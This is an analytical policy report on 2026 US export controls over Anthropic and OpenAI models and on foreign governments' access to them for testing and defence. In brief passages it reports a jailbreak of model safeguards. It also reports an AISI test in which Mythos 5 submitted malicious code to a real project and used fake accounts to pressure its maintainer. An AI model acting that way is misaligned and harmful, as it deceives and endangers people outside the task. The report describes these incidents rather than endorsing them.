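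In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argues that, of the possible targets of such a control, the model's weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the safeguards. The model's outputs might also qualify, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. That could include a working exploit, but not a recipe or a translated letter.

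The reading of the export rules that mattered most to foreign governments, that all remote access is an export, has the weakest legal case. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under the export rules. House members presumably thought that Commerce lacked this power.

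Commerce could reply that access lets a foreign laboratory copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this argument as serious but compares distillation to reverse engineering software. Companies distribute programs as object code, the version that a computer runs, and a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The deemed-export rule nevertheless excludes object code. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a release of the source code, it's hard to see why distillation should make access to a model a release of the model.

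Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### Did the evidence justify it?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable.

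Anthropic later tested that claim on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), three less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already available, though a better bypass might have. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also supported its position in an open letter.

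Kessler said the directive rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's own account would be more useful than either of these, because Kessler and Anthropic both rely on its judgement and seem to draw opposite conclusions from it.

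Officials may also have had a reason they did not give Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* mentions a report, based on one source, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this with the company.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) also asks whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. The directive contained no criteria for lifting it, so Anthropic had to learn them by negotiating.

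### How access came back

Lutnick's next letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list. Quartz (2026) reports that there were roughly 100 of them, and Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model too. A British engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but a British bank could not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

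The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the better-protected version. This makes some sense because the government can vet a hundred organisations, so it depends less on safeguards to stop them misusing the model. Fable 5 was meant for the general public, whom the government can't vet, and only its safeguards kept users from the same underlying abilities.

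On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. It also offered computing power for government research. US officials were therefore promised much more technical information than the directive had demanded.

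Mythos 5 did not immediately return to everyone who had been due to get it. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to include foreign partners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had a new model ready that month, GPT-5.6, with a flagship version called Sol. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked the company to give the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

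OpenAI agreed and started a limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on the exploit-building test ExploitBench with about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the highest danger level in its safety policy.

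OpenAI started with about 20 approved customers, whom it did not name (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). Its executives said in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but they couldn't explain how the White House reached its decisions. OpenAI planned to add some international partners the following week, so the request was not a ban on foreign users.

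The company accepted the delay as the quickest way to a general release. But it wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6, which became generally available two days later. The White House disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

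That is legally accurate, since nobody has identified a rule that would have forced OpenAI to wait, but it is a less convincing description of what happened. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval from government agencies. Less than two weeks earlier, Lutnick had taken a competitor's product off the market.

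### Did the White House take over the choice of recipients?

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration would decide which companies and organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its unnamed sources said the new GOLD EAGLE programme would have to approve partners before a developer could include them in a launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says this would also apply to Project Glasswing and to Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for cyber defenders. The White House again replied that participation was voluntary and that it did not approve releases.

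The report is hard to reconcile with the text of Executive Order 14409, which set up GOLD EAGLE to sort and fix software flaws. Under a separate clause, the developer and the government choose trusted partners together. But the government had just edited OpenAI's customer list and written its own list for Mythos 5, so officials plausibly wanted to make such intervention routine. The public evidence shows that the White House influenced the choice of recipients in two cases, but doesn't establish that it has a veto over every later choice.

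### Using a model, testing it and learning about it

News reports often say that a foreign government has or lacks "access" to a model, and "access" can mean several different things. A government that may *use* a model can run it on its own work, for example to search a tax office's software for flaws. This is useful for defence, but the developer may leave the safeguards on and forbid attempts to break them. A government that may *test* a model can measure its abilities, ideally using a version with reduced safeguards, but it might not be allowed to use the model to scan a hospital network. A government can also receive *technical information*, such as test scores or a list of flaws, without using or testing the model itself.

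The American tools affect these in different ways:

| Tool | Using the model | Testing it | Receiving technical information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence requirement, as in the June directive | Stops foreign users who have no licence | Stops foreign testers too, since they have to run the model | Mostly leaves it alone, but might cover exploits or details of how to build the model |
| Request to limit a release, as with GPT-5.6 | Limits it to approved customers | Depends on the request; the public terms for GPT-5.6 concern customers | No direct effect |
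| Government influence over trusted partners | Affects who gets the model early | No direct effect on separate testing agreements | No direct effect |
| Secrecy rules and confidentiality agreements | No direct effect | No direct effect | Limit what officials or developers may pass on |

The June directive applied to "the Mythos or Fable models". On that wording, a foreign institute would have needed a licence to run either model, even for a safety test that the US government would have welcomed. It could still have received a report on tests CAISI had already finished, if CAISI and Anthropic were willing to share it.

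The rules are less clear for detailed information. According to Mayer Brown, the law defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use a controlled item, while the regulations say "required". A statement that a model completed 22 of 32 steps in a simulated attack doesn't help anyone build or run the model, so it should fall outside the definition. A full description of the training method could fall within it if the model itself is a controlled item. If the model has written an exploit, a separate question is whether the exploit helps someone use controlled attack software.

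A foreign government that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's consent, and may also need the US government's. It may be able to get American test results without access to the model or an export licence, but only if the officials who hold the results are free to share them. The NSA's benchmark is secret, and so are most of CAISI's results. If the Commerce Department lifts an export control on a model, an ally could regain use of it and still not know what US testers found.

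### The government's reasons and the objections

The government said the June directive was meant to keep the models away from hostile military intelligence services. A foreign service that could use Mythos 5 might find flaws in American networks, or distil the model and keep a rough copy. The order in which access returned also fits a policy of securing American systems first, giving defenders the same head start that Project Glasswing was meant to provide.

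A worldwide ban was a crude way to do either. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, so Chinese spies would have needed false identities or someone else's account. A rule against foreign users stops people who give their real nationality, but it stops a spy posing as an American only if the company verifies nationality. Such a rule also can't restrict open-weight models like Kimi. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that export law was designed for things that move across borders, whereas a cloud-hosted model stays in the United States and only its capability becomes available abroad.

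Allies have the strongest complaint. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or any remedy under their contracts. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thinks the directive should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies, and nothing in the letter suggests that it was aimed at them. But a hospital that loses a security tool is just as exposed when the loss is unintended, and its government still has to plan for another cutoff.

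The commercial objection came partly from the president's own side. The administration has a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI, including models, and Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how the directive conflicted with it. The directive gave foreign buyers a reason to keep a Chinese or domestic alternative ready. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned two weeks later that restricting access to the best American models endangered Trump's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

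### How voluntary is a review backed by export controls?

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order. This is the clearest official link between the voluntary review and the export power. A developer may still decline the review without breaking any law, but BIS might respond by limiting who can receive its models.

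Taking part in the review didn't protect Anthropic either. The company let the government test Fable 5 before release and, by one account, had officials' approval, but it lost the model three days after launch. Developers therefore face a real risk if they stay out of the review, but joining offers only fairly weak protection.

The doubts about Commerce's legal authority give developers limited protection. A company could well win in court, but a lawsuit can easily outlast the first months after release, when a frontier model has much of its advantage. Anthropic complied on the day it got the letter and negotiated, so the directive worked without Commerce having to win a case.

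Some coercive power may still be necessary. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, accepts that voluntary frameworks may need it, but calls this use a "blunt kill switch". Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The disagreement is mostly about what evidence officials should need and whether the company gets a hearing first. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest improvement within existing law. Once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control based on them in a temporary category for items not yet on its list, so that every developer would know roughly where the threshold was.

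The directive's harm to American customers also discouraged officials from using it, but that may change. The directive cut off the whole country from Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. If developers start verifying nationality, perhaps to prepare for another such order, Commerce could cut off only foreign users. This would have far fewer drawbacks for Washington but would be no better for the excluded governments.

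### What controls remain in December 2026

The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that a licence is "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports. There is no public sign that Commerce has since imposed a similar requirement on another model, but "is informed" letters are private, and the public learned of this requirement because Anthropic announced it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

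*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a major AI rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in November, covers chips rather than models. In force since 19 November, it requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also tightens controls on chip exports to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Brazil. The licence requirement applies to the physical chip and depends on what the data centre will do with it, so BIS mostly avoids having to argue that remote access is itself an export.

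The same rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put the weights of advanced closed models on the control list but was never enforced. The Diffusion Rule was the only general rule written for model weights, and Commerce has published no replacement for access to models. Whether a foreign government can use or test an American model now depends on the developer, any agreement between the developer and the White House, and whether Commerce sends another letter.

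## What access did Britain, the European Union and other states get?

By mid-April 2026, a British government team had already tested Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a company network. Germany's cyber agency had talked to Anthropic about the model but had not tried it, and the European Commission had just met the company to ask about the risks. Anthropic was based in the United States, and no other country could then compel it to hand over the model. Foreign governments therefore depended on the company's goodwill and, from June, on the US government's.

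The differences are clearest when testing a model is separated from using it for defence and from merely hearing about it.

| | Technical information | Testing | Use for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI's own results; a US briefing on cryptographic weaknesses in December | Mythos Preview in spring; no early access to Mythos 5.1 in September; GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Anthropic was ready to offer Mythos to British banks in April |
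| EU institutions | Meetings with Anthropic from April; formal requests to developers from August | No known test of Mythos | Anthropic invited the EU's cyber agency, which still had no access on 1 July |
| Germany | Talks about how Mythos works | None by mid-April | No known access |

### Britain's early access to Mythos

AISI got Mythos Preview through its voluntary arrangement with Anthropic and published its first results on 13 April, six days after the company announced the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had already acted on the findings. In May AISI published results for a newer version, which did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

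By July AISI was testing Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department lifted its brief export restriction. During this testing, AI agents acted against real people. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt did no real-world harm.

### The model that Anthropic withheld

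Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The model has relaxed safeguards, and only approved Project Glasswing partners could use it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that similar organisations in the United States received it for testing. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic had never before excluded AISI from pre-launch testing of a frontier model, and other companies were still giving the institute early access. eWeek, also citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the decision caused concern in AISI and elsewhere in the British government.

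Anthropic didn't explain the decision. The July incident may have been one reason, since a developer might hesitate to give a more capable model to a tester whose last evaluation had spilled onto the internet, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

A better explanation appeared on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 had also suggested that the US government was involved in decisions about access. It said that the model was available only to some US organisations and that the company was working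 with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

It's unclear when the White House first made the request. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order in September led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Since the model came out on 1 September, the company must have decided by then, so officials had probably told it what they wanted earlier. *Politico* reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

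Butcher also calls the instruction an order, while *Politico* and Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describe a request. Unlike an order, a request needed no legal basis. Both companies still had good reason to comply three months after the export directive.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. If AISI did miss these models, it lost the chance to test them before release, and perhaps to test them with their safeguards off. It could still have used the released versions as an ordinary customer.

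### Why Washington wanted to go first

A senior US official told *Politico* that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. The official added that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Part of this reasoning is sound. If a model can find unpatched flaws, each additional group with access adds some risk of a leak. A government will also want to protect its own networks first. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before anyone else.

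Keeping a model from AISI does little to secure American systems. Testers who send queries to a developer's servers don't hold a copy of the model, so a thief would do better to attack the developer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told *The Guardian* in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Britain's testers had also found weaknesses in American products, and the companies' fixes protected American users too.

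The official's claim about every new model is hard to check. AISI and the US government both tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, though American testers may have started first. If a policy of American priority already existed, it allowed British testing in June but apparently not in September. The two reviews could also overlap, since nothing about an American test requires AISI to wait for it to finish.

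Stan reports that Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. This probably affected its cyber work less than headlines suggested, because AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and resumed most of its testing only by 1 October. The pause doesn't explain the loss of other tests, such as trying to bypass a new model's safeguards before criminals do.

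### The reversal in October

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to Butcher, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. The September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes the change as allowing American developers to share models early without conflict with the administration. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment.

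Britain's access had been interrupted for about six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. These reports don't say whether American agencies still go first, how long they may take or whether the White House could make the same request for the next model. "Reinstated" access could mean that AISI tests alongside CAISI, or that AISI gets whatever time remains between the American review and the launch.

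Britain got its access back without first publicly adopting Washington's view of AI regulation. The day after the *Telegraph* report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that the leading developers could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump had argued that American companies should largely regulate themselves.

### What AISI has tested since

AISI's most important published test since the reversal is of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had access from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the model's launch, to a pre-release version with cyber safeguards off.

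The test used Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which was built with no deliberate way in for attackers. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
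| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. All twelve attempts succeeded, so the true success rate could be anywhere above about 78%, at 95% confidence.

AISI had four days of access, which is short for this kind of work. The twelve runs took a median of more than 15 hours, so AISI must have run several at once to fit them in. The brief access was enough because the model succeeded, and Britain would have learned much less from twelve failures.

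AISI's results also gave the government an independent check on OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", a threshold for cyber capability in its own safety policy, and AISI found that the evidence supported this rating for both Astra models. The NCSC then told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A government that had seen only OpenAI's announcement could have issued the same warning, but without independent evidence for the rating.

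Anthropic appears to have resumed at least some cooperation with AISI. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the model's system card (the developer's published account of its abilities, risks and tests) includes a section on testing by AISI, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The section is in the part of the card on alignment, which concerns whether the model does what people intend, not the part on cyber capabilities. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other developers' models in future. British officials may know how Mythos 5.2 would do on Zero Energy, but AISI has not published a result.

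### Europe's spring of meetings

European officials initially had much less access. *Politico* spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe in April, and only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. According to The Decoder's summary of that reporting, the talks gave the BSI meaningful insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, wanted to know whether tools this powerful would eventually be on the open market.

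The BSI could use such talks to ask about particular systems and to decide how urgently to warn German companies, but it could not verify the answers it received. It also could not run the model against an imitation of a German government network, as AISI could have done with a British one.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to tell *Politico* whether it was in contact with Anthropic. European Commission officials met the company on 15 April, and their spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said afterwards that they had "received certain information". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, Regnier also said that Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, and that the code obliged it to assess and reduce risks even from a service it might never offer in Europe. That duty is weaker than a duty to let the Commission try the model.

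At a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed that she had not gained access to the model through her talks with Anthropic. But she said her office's analysis had found significant capabilities in it. Without access, that analysis must have relied on what Anthropic told the office and what AISI and others had published. LaCasse reports that Anthropic had just turned down a meeting with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

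Some at the hearing thought the lack of access mattered less than the headlines suggested. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already finding and patching their own flaws with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said the problem went well beyond Mythos, and that Europe still had to do basic security work such as applying its existing cyber laws. Both points are reasonable, since attackers can use much weaker models against an organisation that leaves old flaws unpatched. But neither helps a government judge how much more dangerous Mythos is than the tools it can already try.

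### OpenAI's offer

On 11 May *Politico* reported that the Commission was discussing access to a new OpenAI model that could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had offered access in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads these discussions for the company. OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. Osborne said the aim was to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure.

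LaCasse's article describes an offer and talks, although its headline says that OpenAI "grants" access. Osborne was describing the use of a model for defence, not the kind of testing a regulator would want. Tests of OpenAI's model could not have shown what Mythos could do, though they might have given the Commission a rough idea of what the leading models had in common.

The offer was commercially attractive to OpenAI because it made the company look more cooperative than its main competitor while Europe was deciding how to treat both. A government can benefit from such rivalry even if it has no power over either company. The benefit disappears if the companies' home government asks both to wait, as the White House did in September.

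### The invitation to ENISA

Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available to the EU, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Around the beginning of June, Anthropic offered ENISA access. The US export directive came on 12 June, before the offer had led to anything.

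MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the invitation had not yet turned into "effective access". Commerce had withdrawn the licence requirement the day before, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over its foreign partners. The directive may have delayed ENISA's access even after it lapsed, though the Commission's statement doesn't show how much of the delay was due to Washington and how much to Anthropic.

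The invitation would also have met only part of Europe's need. ENISA helps member states defend their networks, so it could have used Mythos to look for flaws. But the AI Office, a separate body, has to judge whether Anthropic is managing the model's risks. It might have learned little unless the terms of access allowed ENISA to test the model's limits and the two bodies could share results.

### What changed for the EU after August

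The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it first used them to demand information. There is no public sign that the office has itself tested Mythos. As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor Anthropic appears to have announced that ENISA or the AI Office has received the model.

Mythos 5.1 left Europe as well as Britain worse off, because Anthropic initially limited the model to organisations in the United States. The position improved somewhat in November, when Anthropic invited organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply through its verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The announcement doesn't describe this offer as limited to Americans, but applicants aren't guaranteed access, and the programmes are for people who want to use the model, not for regulators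 who want to test it.

The EU may have learned more from documents than from its negotiations over access. Anthropic must give the AI Office a Model Report when it sells Fable in Europe. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, that report should also contain a good deal of information about Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, even if no EU official has ever run it. The information's usefulness depends on how candidly Anthropic has described what the model can do without Fable's safeguards.

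### Why did Britain get more than the EU?

Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU AI Act, told *Politico* in April that the EU was left out because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. This explains why the Commission couldn't force Anthropic to cooperate, but not why Britain got better access, since Britain had no such law.

The Decoder attributes the difference mainly to expertise. AISI has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it can pay more than normal government rates. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, but rigid pay scales and a hiring process that took months made it hard to recruit specialists. France and Spain have set up their own AI bodies, which may spread Europe's few experts more thinly.

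This account of the spring is convincing. Anthropic benefited from working with AISI, whose testers could find weaknesses the company had missed and publish a credible measurement of its model, while the Commission mostly had questions to ask. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin non-profit KIRA, added that Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier models, whereas Britain had been building relationships with developers since 2023.

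Expertise explains much less about what happened in September. AISI was as skilled as it had been in April, but it lost access to Anthropic's newest model. A minister's lobbying restored that access, which suggests that Britain's diplomatic relationship with the United States now matters alongside AISI's technical reputation. Germany's BSI and the AI Office could face the same obstacle even if they hired better testers.

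### Glasswing's expansion and other governments

Project Glasswing began as a largely American group. Agence France-Presse reported in April that none of the 40 organisations to which Anthropic had offered early access were from outside the United States. The launch partners included JPMorganChase, so one of America's largest banks could use Mythos to search its systems while most foreign banks could not.

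Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told Bloomberg on 15 April that he wanted to raise Mythos with his counterparts in other countries, because they all had an interest in a resilient financial system. PYMNTS reported that officials and bankers outside the United States more broadly worried that they would not get the same information as Americans. The concern was justified, because banks in different countries send one another payments all day and use much of the same software, so a Canadian bank can still have a flaw that an American bank has fixed.

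Champagne was asking other governments to take up the problem, and there is no public sign that his intervention got Canada's government access to the model. The same week, Anthropic was reportedly ready to extend Glasswing to Britain's banks. This would let the banks find flaws in their own systems, but financial regulators would still depend on them to report what they found. Regulators might also have to judge the risk of a model that the banks they supervise know better than they do.

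On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing further, adding about 150 members in 15 countries, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. ICTbusiness describes the new members as companies. The invitation to ENISA shows that Anthropic was willing to admit at least one public body, but the governments of the 15 countries did not necessarily get access, or even learn what the companies found.

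A power company in one of those countries might tell its national cyber agency about a serious flaw, and some laws require reports of actual attacks. But a company usually has no reason to pass on everything it learns from a model, and its contract may forbid it. The expansion also came only ten days before the export directive, and some partners abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5 after Commerce had lifted the directive.

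### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December

The most recent case involved a discovery made by models rather than access to them. On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

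According to the companies, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They also don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their switch to these standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

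Britain learned of the discovery when the United States briefed the NCSC, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, a December report by The Record. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, and it also saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is valuable to everyone else because it has its own cryptographers and no product to sell. But the public account doesn't establish whether those cryptographers checked the mathematics or relied on the Americans' conclusions.

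The difference matters because this kind of information is unusually easy to share. Once someone has written down a mathematical weakness, experts can often check it without having used the model that found it. The United States could therefore give an ally everything it needs to confirm the finding without giving it access to an unreleased model. By contrast, to verify that a model can break into a network, a government needs the model or a detailed record of its runs.

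The same quality makes the details dangerous. Anyone who understands the weakness may be able to exploit it, and developers cannot filter how the mathematics is used or withdraw it after a leak. The companies therefore have a strong reason to keep their methods secret while people replace the affected systems. This secrecy also leaves the US government to decide which other states learn the details and when.

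States without a briefing have the companies' statement, the NCSC's confirmation and some press reporting. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. A finance ministry in Ottawa or Tokyo can act on this information by moving to the post-quantum standards sooner, but it can't work out which of its systems to replace first until it learns which algorithms are weak.

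## What does a state lose without early access, and what can it do about it?

No government appears to have published an account of what it lost by getting a model late, so estimates have to rely on what other governments and companies did with the same model. That evidence is fairly good for some losses and limited for others.

### Time to find and fix flaws

In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A government that believes this wants to search its own systems for flaws before attackers do. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had used Mythos to find more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May, and a government without access to it couldn't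 run the same search.

Much of that work also helps outsiders. If an American company uses Mythos to fix a flaw in the Linux kernel, the patch protects a ministry in Lisbon as well as one in Washington. But no Glasswing partner is likely to search a program that Portugal's tax office wrote for itself, so the loss is greatest for software that only one country uses. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws Mythos would have found in such software, and no investigator has publicly traced an attack to such a flaw.

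Patches made elsewhere also protect only the people who have installed them. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and its code is public. Its makers publish a security fix before the update containing it reaches users, so an attacker can read the fix and work out which flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test of this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned published fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

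The attacker in this test didn't need a frontier model, because the fix showed where to look. American users face the same risk, so it isn't specific to states without early access. But a government can't simply wait for Glasswing's patches, because each one gives attackers a hint about the flaw, and a hospital that installs updates once a quarter leaves them months to exploit it.

Security teams may also have less time for each flaw than they used to. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical disclosures, including flaws in PHP and GitLab, that people called "Black October". He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency responders were strained, though he thinks this looks like the system working. A team that started searching in April could have dealt with some of its own flaws before that rush.

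### How much time does an 85-day delay cost?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 1 July, 85 days later, the EU still had no effective access. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose it takes about 195 days, the middle of that range, before anyone can download a model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview.

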